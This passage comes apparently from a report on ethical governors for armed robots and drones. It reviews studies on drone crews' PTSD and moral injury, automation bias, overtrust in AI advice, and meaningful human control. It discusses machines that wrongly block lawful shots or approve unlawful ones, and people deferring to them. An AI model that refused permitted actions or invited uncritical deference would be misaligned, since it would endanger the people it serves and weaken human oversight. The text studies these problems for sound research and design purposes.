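A well-known argument from 2010 concerns the "cubicle warrior", who controls an armed robot from a desk far from the battlefield:

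1. People are responsible for an act only if they do it voluntarily and know what they are doing.
2. Screens and game-like controls lead operators to see the enemy as less than human.
3. This produces moral disengagement, so operators' consciences no longer restrain them.
4. A disengaged operator doesn't fully grasp what the weapon does to people, so nobody can reasonably hold the operator responsible.

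According to this argument, governors will make things worse because operators will monitor decisions instead of making them. People who believe they have little control tend to go along with decisions, even harmful ones.

Some of the evidence that screens numb soldiers is poor. One quotation used in this argument compares killing people to squashing an ant. Steven Green, an American infantryman, said it to a reporter in Iraq in 2006, after describing how he had shot a man at a checkpoint. The quotation is wrongly attributed to a cubicle warrior, and it actually shows that a soldier can become callous without a screen.

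The argument also includes the point that drone crews suffer stress, and a discussion of proposals to reduce it by replacing live video with abstract images. If video already made killing feel like a game, there would be less stress to reduce. But the warning about abstract images does apply to governors. A display that showed the word "permitted" instead of a picture of the target might spare the crew some distress, but it would also remove what might have made them object.

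### What drone crews report

Drone crews see much of what their weapons do. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) estimate in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* that full-time US Air Force drone operators watch 30 to 50 hours of live war footage a week. Crews track people, take part in strikes and inspect the damage, and may see civilians or allied troops die.

Chappelle and colleagues surveyed these operators anonymously about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A later Air Force survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), covered only operators who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, used medical records instead. All three measured drone crews directly:

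| Study | Drone operators | Share with PTSD symptoms or diagnosis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084, Air Force | 4.3% met the symptom criteria | 10–18% of troops returning from deployment |
| *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* | 715, Air Force | 6.15% met the symptom criteria | None |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856, Army | 3.26% received a diagnosis | 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers |

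These rates don't support the popular claim that drone crews suffer as much PTSD as soldiers in combat. After allowing for differences such as age and combat experience, Nelson and colleagues found that drone operators had a 34% lower hazard of a diagnosis. But doctors had screened the operators less often, and those who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers after adjustment, so some cases may have gone unnoticed.

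Only 49% of the operators answered the Air Force's 2014 survey. A quarter of those who did had been on combat deployments before they joined drone units, so some of their symptoms may date from those deployments.

The rates also do not show that screens make killing painless. The most common symptoms in the 2014 survey included "feeling distant or cut off from others", poor sleep, irritability, trouble concentrating and loss of interest in things the operators used to enjoy. Brandon Bryant, who ran the cameras for drone pilots for about five years, described dreams in which the people he had watched on screen died repeatedly, according to CBS News' *Emotional Toll Taxes Military Drone Operators Too*. This is only one account, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators see the people on screen only as figures in a game.

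A low rate of PTSD among operators isn't evidence of disengagement. An operator without symptoms may be numb, or may have thought hard about each strike and come to terms with it. To tell which, researchers would have to ask operators what they remember about the people they killed and whether they still think the strikes were right.

### Moral injury

PTSD is also the wrong measure for much of what critics fear. *Moral injury in modern warfare* (Braun, 2026) distinguishes PTSD, which is mainly a response to threat, from moral injury, which involves a violation of deeply held moral expectations. Moral injury is lasting distress from having committed, failed to prevent or witnessed such a violation. An operator in Nevada may suffer it without ever being in danger.

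This definition follows one that the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues proposed in 2009. *Moral Injury in Elite Sport* recounts that the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay had earlier defined moral injury as lasting harm caused when someone with legitimate authority betrays what is right. Doctors don't classify moral injury as a psychiatric disorder, according to *Moral Injury and Post‐Traumatic Stress Disorder in War*, so a count of PTSD diagnoses, such as Nelson and colleagues' count, can't show how common it is.

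A governor could make moral injury more or less likely, depending on what it does:

| Governor's decision | Outcome | Possible effect on the soldier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an unlawful shot | Civilians survive | One cause of moral injury fewer | Inferred from drone crews |
| Allows an unlawful shot | A child dies | Guilt, or a sense of betrayal by the force that approved the governor | Guilt inferred from drone crews; betrayal argued only |
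| Blocks a lawful shot | Comrades die | Guilt at failing to protect them, and anger at the rule | Argued only, by analogy with surgeons |

A governor that prevented some bystander deaths would probably spare some operators symptoms of PTSD. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) reports that in the 2019 Air Force survey, the number of incidents in which bystanders died and a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death both predicted these symptoms. These are correlations, though, and PTSD may itself make operators blame themselves more.

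The Belgian cadets felt less responsible when they had AI advice. If soldiers likewise feel less responsible for what a governor allows, they may suffer less guilt afterwards. But the prospect of guilt probably also makes soldiers more careful, so reducing it could put civilians at greater risk.

Soldiers may also feel guilty about deaths they did not choose to cause. A pilot who fired can review the decision and the video, and conclude that it was a mistake or that nobody could have known. A soldier who launched an aircraft with an authorising governor did not decide to take the shot, but may still see the dead child on the screen. Braun, writing from clinical experience, argues that technology and fragmented chains of responsibility don't create moral injury by themselves, but change how soldiers experience responsibility and complicate recovery. Braun's argument fits the governor well,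 but it is based on a clinician's reflection rather than measurement.

Shay's definition suggests that a crew might feel betrayed as well as guilty if officers had promised them that the governor would stop unlawful shots and it then allowed one. *Compromised Conscience* includes betrayal by one's own organisation among the events that can cause moral injury in soldiers.

The nearest evidence on wrongly blocked shots comes from medicine. *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons* (Ryu, Martin and colleagues, 2023) studied 20 surgeons who had deployed to Afghanistan and Iraq. One main source of their distress was the medical rules of engagement, which forced them, for example, to transfer civilian patients. A gunner whose weapon stays locked while the enemy fires on his friends might feel something similar. The comparison is loose because the sample was small and a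 surgeon's duty is to treat patients, not to attack.

Whether soldiers would be better off overall depends mostly on how many wrongful deaths the governor prevents. Suppose a crew would witness ten such deaths without the governor, and it prevents six. Each of the remaining four would have to cause two and a half times as much psychological harm to cancel the benefit. If the governor prevented only one, each of the remaining nine would have to cause only about 11% more harm. An effective governor would therefore probably reduce moral injury, but a weak one could easily increase it.

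Better data on drone crews may be coming. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders a study of PTSD, moral injury and burnout among operators of remotely piloted aircraft, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. Researchers will still have to infer how a governor affects crews unless some of those studied use one.

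### Whether moral skill decays

In 2004 the American sniper Paul Scharre and his team were watching infiltration routes near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six, scouting for Taliban fighters, came towards them with some goats. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, retells the story from Scharre's book *Army of None*. Scharre writes that the law of war allowed them to shoot the girl, but nobody on the team suggested it.

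A governor coded with the same reading of the law would not have protected her. She would have depended on people who could see that a permitted shot was wrong. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that soldiers could lose this moral skill, as she calls it. Vallor took the idea of deskilling from Harry Braverman, who described how factories moved craftsmen's knowledge into machines and management.

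Vallor argues that people acquire moral skills by practising them, with good examples to follow and real consequences. She thinks classrooms and simulators are not enough for soldiers, because only war teaches what words such as "courage" and "discipline" require. If machines take over the fighting, the people who supervise them will never get that practice. A supervisor should have more practical wisdom than whoever they supervise, and Vallor asks what wisdom these people could offer the machines.

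Hovd doubts that soldiers can learn military virtue only in war. Vallor's model of that virtue is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd points out that Thompson had been a boy scout and an active churchgoer, and that his family in Georgia opposed the racism around them. Thompson may have learned much of what he needed before he saw combat. Hovd adds that if military virtue could be learned only in war, civilians would be unfit to oversee an army, and most soldiers would see too little combat to learn it.

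This is a good answer to the claim that future soldiers will never acquire moral skill, but a less convincing one to the claim that they will lose it. Thompson already had a good character when he went to Vietnam, but he hadn't spent years confirming the decisions of a machine that was usually right.

Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from changes in the institution than from changes in its members. When a basketball league changes its rules, a player can become less effective without losing any ability. Similarly, cheap drones let the United States carry out far more strikes. Its lawyers argued that the technology itself was lawful, but Hovd thinks this way of judging left out the scale of the campaign and what it was like to live under armed aircraft.

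The prototype governor's damage table has the same fault, because it never adds up the harm from separate attacks. Hovd sees little wrong with moving ethical knowledge from soldiers into technology and procedures, as long as the institution as a whole keeps it. An army would lose that knowledge if it dismissed its lawyers once engineers had coded the constraints.

Vallor and Hovd offer arguments rather than measurements, but researchers have measured deskilling in work that depends on noticing things. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Spotting a growth is not a moral judgement, but a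 soldier has to notice that a torn shirt is a sign of surrender before deciding what to do.

A test for moral deskilling in soldiers would need scenes like the one with the girl and the goats, in which the rules permit a shot that a good soldier would refuse. Questions about the law alone would not show whether soldiers had lost the judgement to refuse it. The test would also need a comparison group who did the same job without a governor, because a year of combat might weaken people's judgement by itself.

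### Comrades who can't bleed

Soldiers can become attached to robots. The researcher Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal specialists, some of whom named their robots and felt sad or angry when an explosion destroyed one. They said these feelings did not affect their work. The interviews are direct evidence from military personnel, but the sample was small, the specialists may not have noticed effects on their work, and the robots were remote-controlled machines that protected their users.

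Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, explain people's attachment to robots by their tendency to see goals and intentions in machines. They think this tendency could be useful, because soldiers beside an autonomous vehicle have to anticipate what it will do next and have no time to study its software. They also warn of added risks, and say that research on how military personnel experience such machines is at an early stage.

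Kinne and Stojanov (2016), in *Grounding Drones’ Ethical Use Reasoning*, consider what might go wrong in a platoon that includes robots with ethical governors. Soldiers might do something morally questionable to protect a robot they regard as a comrade. They might resent a machine that others consider more ethical than they are, or try to outdo it by becoming more lethal. They might also come to doubt their own moral judgement and leave decisions to the robot. These scenarios are imagined, so they are useful as a list of things to watch for in trials but not as evidence of how often they would happen.

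In a 2017 essay for the Modern War Institute, Dan Maurer, a US Army lawyer, imagines a robot called Joe. Joe carries the squad's supplies, stands guard at night and tells dirty jokes, but he cannot suffer, feel afraid or desert. Maurer asks whether soldiers would risk their lives to save Joe, and whether a robot that cannot shed blood could belong to a "band of brothers". Maurer says he would rather see soldiers become irrationally attached to a droid than become as mechanical as it is.

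Maurer's question reflects a worry about how robots would affect a unit bound by shared danger. Soldiers who depend on one another for survival fear letting their comrades down. This fear keeps them going under fire and may also restrain them, since few people want to disgrace themselves in front of friends. A robot takes no comparable risk and feels no shame, and Kinne and Stojanov add that it can't lead by example. In theory, if robots replaced enough of the squad, the remaining soldiers might have less reason to fight or behave well.

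Drone crews offer some indirect support. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes operators as isolated because they lack the camaraderie of troops who deploy together. But distance from the fighting doesn't always break these ties. According to Nelson and colleagues, the Army may assign drone operators directly to the fighting units they support, so they can know the people they see wounded on screen. In any case, placing a robot beside a squad would not put its soldiers in different countries.

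The loyalty that sustains a unit can also protect members who commit abuses. Many of the troops in the 2006 Iraq survey did not agree that they would report a comrade for harming a noncombatant. A weaker bond might therefore make some abuses easier to expose. Whether civilians would gain or lose depends on whether loyalty in a particular unit mostly restrains misconduct or mostly hides it.

Replacing soldiers with robots also reduces the number of pairs of comrades in a squad. Eight soldiers form 28 pairs. If robots replace two of them, the remaining six form only 15, and there are two fewer people who might object to an unlawful order. This loss comes from removing soldiers, so it would be the same if the robots had no governor. A force that put a blocking governor on a weapon its soldiers already aim would add a legal check without removing anyone from the squad.

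## Trust in a machine that can permit, refuse and report

A squad that keeps all its soldiers and adds a blocking governor still has to work out how much to rely on the governor. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help you achieve your objectives when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its performance justifies, and overtrust means relying on it more than that.

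How much a gunner should rely on a governor depends on whether it blocks or allows a shot, so trusting both verdicts equally is a mistake. If a governor with a good map of hospitals blocks a shot because the blast would reach one, the gunner should nearly always believe it. If the same governor allows a shot, he learns only that it found no violation of its coded rules, which doesn't help him judge whether a man waving a torn shirt is surrendering.

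Psychologists use "automation bias" for relying too much on automated systems, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a program's advice in favour of one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS *Vincennes* as an example of aversion. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner, and the crew rejected the identification.

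Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, acting on wrong advice, and errors of omission, failing to act because no alarm sounded. A governor's approval is little more than the absence of an alarm, so a crew that fires after a wrong approval arguably makes both errors at once.

A more accurate governor may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a governor wrongly approves one shot in 500 and a crew sees it judge ten shots a week, wrong approvals will be nearly a year apart on average, and the crew may stop looking for them.

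### When the machine agrees

Holbrook and colleagues tested how much people relied on an AI that was no better than chance. They ran two pre-registered experiments, publishing their plans and predictions before collecting the data. The participants were students and members of the public, and the AI gave advice but could not block a shot.

Each participant flew 12 simulated drone missions. In each mission, eight aerial photographs appeared for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible. It disagreed in half of the missions, whether or not the participant was right.

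| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
| Accuracy of first judgements | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Judgements reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing that went against the first judgement after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

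People in the second experiment did worse than chance (50%) when the robot disagreed with them.

The reversal rates include both correct and wrong first judgements. For the first experiment, we can estimate how often people gave up a correct judgement if we assume that their first judgements were as accurate in the disputed missions as in the rest. Accuracy fell by 18.3 points, so reversals of correct judgements exceeded reversals of wrong ones by that much. Together they made up 58.3% of the disputed missions, so people reversed correct judgements in 38.3% of those missions, or about 53% of the times the robot disputed a correct judgement. The same calculation gives 70% for the second experiment, but it also implies that people there reversed correct judgements more often than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite, so the assumption probably fails there.

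Someone who is unsure may reasonably listen to a competent partner, but the participants were wrong to think the robot competent. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although nobody had told them how often either was right.

A governor's approval more closely resembles the missions in which the robot agreed with people. Its agreement carried no information, but it raised their confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments. A crew might likewise feel surer of a shot because the governor has allowed it. A plain screen probably wouldn't prevent this, since people reversed 65.1% of the judgements the AI disputed when it communicated through a text box and 67.9% when it looked and spoke like a person.

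More reassuringly, people were less willing to change their minds when they had judged those on the ground to be civilians than when they had judged them to be enemies, so they showed some resistance to being persuaded to kill.

But the task was to remember a symbol, so it tested whether people defer to a machine about facts, not whether they treat its approval as proof that a shot is right.

### Advice about what is right

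In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues tested moral advice on 62 US military cadets. For three months the cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21.

The cadets then faced five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million. After giving a first answer, each cadet received written advice from the assistant to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. The cadet answered again, received the opposite advice to minimise civilian deaths, and gave a final answer.

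After the first advice, 30 of the 62 changed their answer (20 of the 41 with the robot and 10 of the 21 with the human). After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed it again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer.

The study had no group without advice, so it can't show how many cadets would have changed their minds just because they were asked again. However, nearly all the changes after the first advice went in the direction the assistant recommended, which is unlikely if the cadets were only having second thoughts.

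The fixed order is a bigger problem. Every cadet received the advice about total deaths first, so the swing back towards civilians could have several explanations. The cadets may have found the second argument more convincing, followed whichever advice came last, or been glad of an excuse to return to what they already believed. Giving half of them the advice in reverse order would have helped to separate these explanations.

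The groups were also too small to show that the robot and the human changed people's minds about equally often. The true difference could be as large as about 25 percentage points in either direction.

Most cadets gave reasons of their own, such as the lower number of deaths, and few wrote that they were just following the assistant. Some cadets with the robot adviser wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the robot group as a whole changed their answers as often as the group with a human adviser. A force that only asks soldiers whether they trust a governor may therefore learn little about how much they rely on it.

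These results suggest that a machine can change what people judge to be right, at least briefly. But the assistant gave the cadets a moral argument, while a governor that allows a shot gives none. A single contrary message also undid much of the effect, but a crew in combat may never receive one.

### Labels that made no difference

The Australian experiments in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* found no significant effect. Researchers at UNSW Canberra asked officer cadets to play a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. In clips of about 20 seconds, a person came into view and produced either a rifle or a camera in some clips, and either a gun or a phone in others. On-screen labels identifying things in the clips were correct, wrong or absent.

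Fifty-four cadets watched clear footage. The researchers suspected that the labels had made no difference because everything was so easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. These are the shares of correct decisions:

| Label on screen | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The researchers present these figures as results for one of their two sets of clips, but the figures average to the overall rates, so they probably cover both. The 27 cadets in the blurred round made only about 108 decisions with each kind of label, so that round could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

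Half of the labels were wrong by design, so they were no help in deciding whether to shoot, and the cadets were right to ignore them. Many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

The cadets' own reading of the footage was sometimes wrong too. In the set with the rifle and the camera, the researchers' statistical model gives about a 94% chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but 32% when the same person carried a camera, in clear footage with wrong labels. So about two-thirds of cadets would have shot someone holding a camera, which the researchers attribute to its unusual shape. The cadets usually felt sure of their decisions, even the wrong ones. A reliable label might have prevented the shooting, but only if the cadets had been willing to believe it.

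### Why the results differ

The American participants in the drone experiments and the Australian cadets both worked with an AI that was right half the time. The Americans relied on it heavily and the Australians hardly at all. These differences between the studies may explain why:

| | Holbrook and colleagues | Tossell and colleagues | *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* |
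|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Which symbol a photograph had carried | How many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice | Whether a person in view was a threat |
| Could they check for themselves? | No, the symbol had gone | No, the dispute was about values | Yes, the object was on the screen |
| Could they notice the AI's mistakes? | No | No | Yes |
| When the advice came | After a first answer | After a first answer | During the scene |
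| Effect | Most disputed judgements reversed | About half changed their answer | None significant |

The most likely explanation is that people rely on a machine when they can't check what it tells them. Timing may also matter. Someone who has just answered, hears a disagreement and is then asked again may take the second question as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

Military training could also explain some of the difference. Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused this, and fewer than half of the invited cadets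 volunteered. The cadets who worked with the robot assistant also had military training, but about half of them changed their answer when the question was moral.

If this explanation is right, crews will question a governor's approval when they can see the target and the people around it. They will be more willing to accept it when it depends on something they cannot see, such as how many people are indoors or whether the damage counts as "low", even though these are some of the governor's least reliable judgements.

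### When the machine withholds fire

Suppose a machine gun in an upstairs window of a school has pinned down a patrol in the road. The patrol's armed robot has a clear line of fire, but its weapon stays locked because the map marks the school as protected. The law might allow the shot because the enemy is fighting from the building, or forbid it if the robot's sensors have detected thirty children on the ground floor. The soldiers need to know whether the robot has detected children, but so far they can tell only that it isn't firing.

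There seems to be no experiment on how soldiers react in such a case. The nearest evidence is a 2019 survey of more than 800 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Galliott and Wyatt, in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report how willing the cadets were to deploy in a team with four kinds of robot:

| What the robot could do | Response |
|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator | 3.3% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
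| Perform some preprogrammed functions by itself | About 6% unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
| Use force by preprogrammed decisions in predefined areas | 51.7% willing or somewhat willing |
| Decide on the use of force independently | 41.9% (Navy), 48.2% (Army) and 50% (Air Force) unwilling or somewhat unwilling |

The third kind is close to Arkin's prototype with its kill boxes, and only a slim majority of cadets would deploy beside it. In each service, at most half of the cadets were unwilling to deploy with the fourth kind, and in two services fewer than half were. The other cadets were willing or unsure. These figures don't support Galliott and Wyatt's statement that a majority would not deploy with it.

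The survey asked about robots that use force, so it can't show what cadets think of a robot that refuses to. A cadet might distrust an independent robot because it could shoot the wrong people, and a governor would make that cadet more willing to deploy. But another cadet might worry that the robot would fail to shoot when needed, and a governor would increase that worry.

Between 83% and 89% of the cadets considered it important that autonomous systems could reduce harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians, but fewer than 12% said the same of harm to enemy combatants. A governor that holds fire to protect schoolchildren while soldiers are under attack puts one group the cadets want to protect at risk for the sake of another. Soldiers may well feel the most resentment when it holds fire because an enemy soldier is wounded or surrendering, as the law requires, since few cadets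 rated that person's safety as important.

Soldiers also need to be able to tell a lawful refusal from a fault. Two features that Galliott and Wyatt list in separate work would help: a way to confirm that the robot has understood a command, and a way to find out how confident it is in its decisions.

Most respondents with military experience in Moshkina and Arkin's survey accepted in principle that a robot may refuse an unethical order, but they answered at a computer, not under fire. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) note in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* that data on how algorithmic combat affects military personnel remain limited.

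Soldiers may soon lose trust in a governor that wrongly refuses to fire. If it blocks 2% of lawful shots and a squad attempts 50 during a deployment, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Many of the Australian cadets stopped trusting the labels after one harmless mistake in a simulation. A squad that loses a friend while its weapon is locked will probably react more strongly, even if the governor's other refusals were all correct. The squad might then leave the robot behind or press its commander to switch the rule off.

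Soldiers' acceptance of a governor will depend heavily on whose weapon it controls. If a robot refuses to fire, soldiers lose its support but still have their rifles, whereas a governor that locks a soldier's own weapon takes away that soldier's means of self-defence. The Australian survey covered only robots, so it may overstate how willing soldiers would be to accept a governor on the weapons they carry.

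### Robots as witnesses

Arkin hoped that robots working beside soldiers would deter violations as well as report them. But in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report for the US Navy's research office, Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney worried that a robot watching its own side could damage the cohesion of a squad, whose members have to trust one another to fight well.

The usual reply is that soldiers should report these crimes anyway. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches, and US military policy extends a duty to report to everyone in the force. So the robot takes away no right, because nobody has a right to comrades who will hide a murder. This convincingly answers soldiers who want to keep crimes secret, but it doesn't show that cohesion would survive, and a less cohesive squad might lose people who had done nothing wrong.

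How much a robot witness would add depends on how often soldiers now stay silent about wrongdoing. The 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq suggests that many would not report it. The Australian report on vision AI describes the case of Alexander Blackman, a British Royal Marine who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and told his teammates, "Obviously, this doesn't go anywhere, fellas". A helmet camera had recorded the killing, and a court convicted him of murder after investigators found the footage. An appeal court later reduced the conviction to manslaughter.

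The camera in that case recorded the crime but didn't report it. This difference matters for cohesion because a robot that sends its own reports will sometimes accuse innocent soldiers. Suppose it observes 1,000 encounters, five of which involve a violation. If it flags 90% of the violations and 2% of the lawful encounters, it will send about 24 reports, and about 20 of them will be wrong. Soldiers who had behaved well would then have good reason to keep away from it. If the robot only stores footage, people decide whether to accuse someone and can look at the footage in context, but a commander who wants to protect the unit can leave the footage unwatched or delete it.

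Evidence that being recorded improves conduct is mixed at best. In a randomised trial with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, David Yokum and colleagues found that body cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force. Police work differs from war, and officers may already have expected bystanders to film them. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a robot's presence alone would improve soldiers' conduct much.

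A governor's log records every shot it blocks, so it can be used as evidence of what soldiers tried to do, even if nobody designed it for that. A soldier who tried to fire at a truck beside a clinic may have made an honest mistake, and the governor prevented the harm. If lawyers treat each blocked shot as an attempted crime, soldiers will learn to avoid weapons with governors. But a soldier who keeps trying to shoot civilians will go unnoticed if nobody checks the log, until he uses a weapon without a governor.

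Making the robot more accurate won't fully settle whether soldiers trust it. A soldier may know that it is nearly always right and still not want it in the squad, because it serves the army's objectives and its reports may one day be used as evidence against him.

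## Arranging the team so that soldiers keep judging

The philosopher Peter Asaro would start with the person who decides whether to fire, rather than with the rules a machine must enforce, as Arkin's group did. Asaro (2009) argued that the design of any remote-controlled weapon affects its users' ethical decisions. In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) calls his alternative "modelling the moral user". Designers would first find out which ethical problems users face, how they solve them and which information helps, then build the system around the users' decisions.

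Asaro objects that a governor makes ethical rules a black box that people install without considering the context of each decision. He asks whether a gun that won't fire at innocent people makes him more ethical or just less likely to shoot them. Being less likely to be shot matters most to the innocent people, but the gun protects them only in situations its rules cover. In other situations they depend on the gunner's judgement, which the black box does not improve.

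He still likes the idea of a governor, and suggests that it could warn a human operator and require an override. But he rejects Arkin's claim that it could outperform people in general, because real battles will always include cases that nobody designed for.

Asaro answers two common objections to relying on human judgment in combat: people have too much information and too little time. He says technology can filter the information and show how and when it was collected and how reliable it is. On the lack of time, he cites the American "Star Wars" missile defence plan, whose supporters wanted automatic retaliation because they thought humans react too slowly. If an attack too fast for humans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and an automatic system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake, automation makes catastrophe more likely. This argument is good for rare attacks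 but weaker for a ship that comes under missile fire every week.

### Two conditions for control

Campaigners and diplomats use "meaningful human control" to mean that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for such control.

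The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it, even when those facts change. For example, it should detect children at the target without reporting any who aren't there. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

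The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. Tracing fails if this understanding is split between people, for example when programmers know the machine's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the machine.

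Arkin's prototype meets the tracking condition only in part. It responds to reasons that lawyers have coded, and under the theory lawyers' reasons can count as well as the operator's. But it blocked the attack on the funeral because of the cemetery, so it had the same fault as the program that relied on snow.

It probably fails the tracing condition too. The operator signs for the mission without seeing the certainty threshold or the recognition software's error rate, while the engineers who know those figures may feel that the shot is the operator's responsibility. A force could fix this by requiring one named officer to study the test results and accept responsibility for using the weapon.

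Even then, the soldiers beside the robot might understand very little, because only one person in the chain has to be informed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly address this with a duty to check before a flight. The pilot should find out whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and the designers should make that check possible. Likewise, a patrol would need to see the robot's protected sites and error rates before leaving base. Control doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon can satisfy both conditions for control.

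### Whether people can exercise such control

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people can keep enough control over AI-enabled weapons to act as moral agents. She gives three kinds of reason:

- People reason slowly about hard choices and quickly about routine ones. Fast computer output encourages the quick kind, which ignores doubt and missing evidence.
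- To intervene well, operators need a mental model of how the machine works. Building one takes time, and a software update can make it wrong.
- Some weapons finish an engagement within seconds. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can manually.

She adds that an operator may know a human commander's prejudices well enough to challenge an order, but can't see the biases in a program's data.

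These are strong objections to an authorising governor, which can release a weapon before anyone has looked at the target. They are weaker against a veto on a weapon that a soldier aims, because the soldier doesn't have to act faster than the machine. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might overcome some of the limits, and that meaningful human control is a useful legal concept. Her case rests on general research about people and computers, not on tests of governors, so it is better read as a list of faults for designers to avoid than as proof that every design will fail.

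### A refusal near a clinic

An invented example shows how the design choices work. At dusk, a patrol of six soldiers sees two people 180 metres away carrying a long object beside a wall. The corporal thinks the object is a rocket launcher and tells the patrol's armed robot to fire. The governor blocks the shot because the people are 60 metres from a clinic.

The force first chooses whether the governor can only veto shots or can also authorise them. Here it can only veto, so the corporal had to judge the target before the governor checked it. With an authorising governor, the robot might have proposed and blocked the shot by itself, and he might have learned of it only from the log. If the same two people had been 150 metres from the clinic and looked slightly more like a rocket team, the robot could have killed them without his approval.

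No experiment has compared the two kinds of governor. In the civilian drone study by Faas and colleagues, participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with a choice, decided faster, and felt they knew less about the situation. This suggests that a refusal should leave the corporal a real decision. He could hold fire, send up a small drone for a closer look, move the patrol behind cover, or ask a superior to join him in an override. Without such options, a veto might make him feel that he has no say in what happens.

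### Recording the soldier's judgement first

The corporal could record what he thinks he sees, and why, before the governor's result appears. For example, he might select "weapon, fairly sure" and say "long tube, two people, keeping low". The record will then show if he changes his mind after seeing the result. Without the first entry, nobody could tell whether he had judged the target himself or just accepted the governor's refusal.

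There is no direct evidence that this keeps soldiers judging. In the American drone experiments and the study of cadets with a robot assistant, people who had given a first answer still often changed it to match the machine's. But in 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three interfaces meant to make people think before accepting AI advice about healthier ingredients for meals, including one that asked for an answer before it showed the advice. Taken together, the three made people rely less on wrong advice than they did when the advice was simply explained, but people disliked the most effective ones. Soldiers may dislike an extra step even more, so they should be able to complete it in a few seconds with a spoken sentence instead of a form.

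### What the screen shows

If the screen shows only "blocked", the corporal can't tell a lawful refusal from a fault. A better screen would tell him this:

| Item | What the corporal sees |
|---|---|
| Rule | No firing within 100 m of a medical site; the target is 60 m from the clinic |
| Identification | Weapon, score 0.83; this mission requires 0.95 |
| Age of the information | Camera image 3 seconds old; clinic's map entry last checked 5 months ago |
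| Movement | Both people are walking towards the clinic |
| Not checked | Whether they are carrying a patient |

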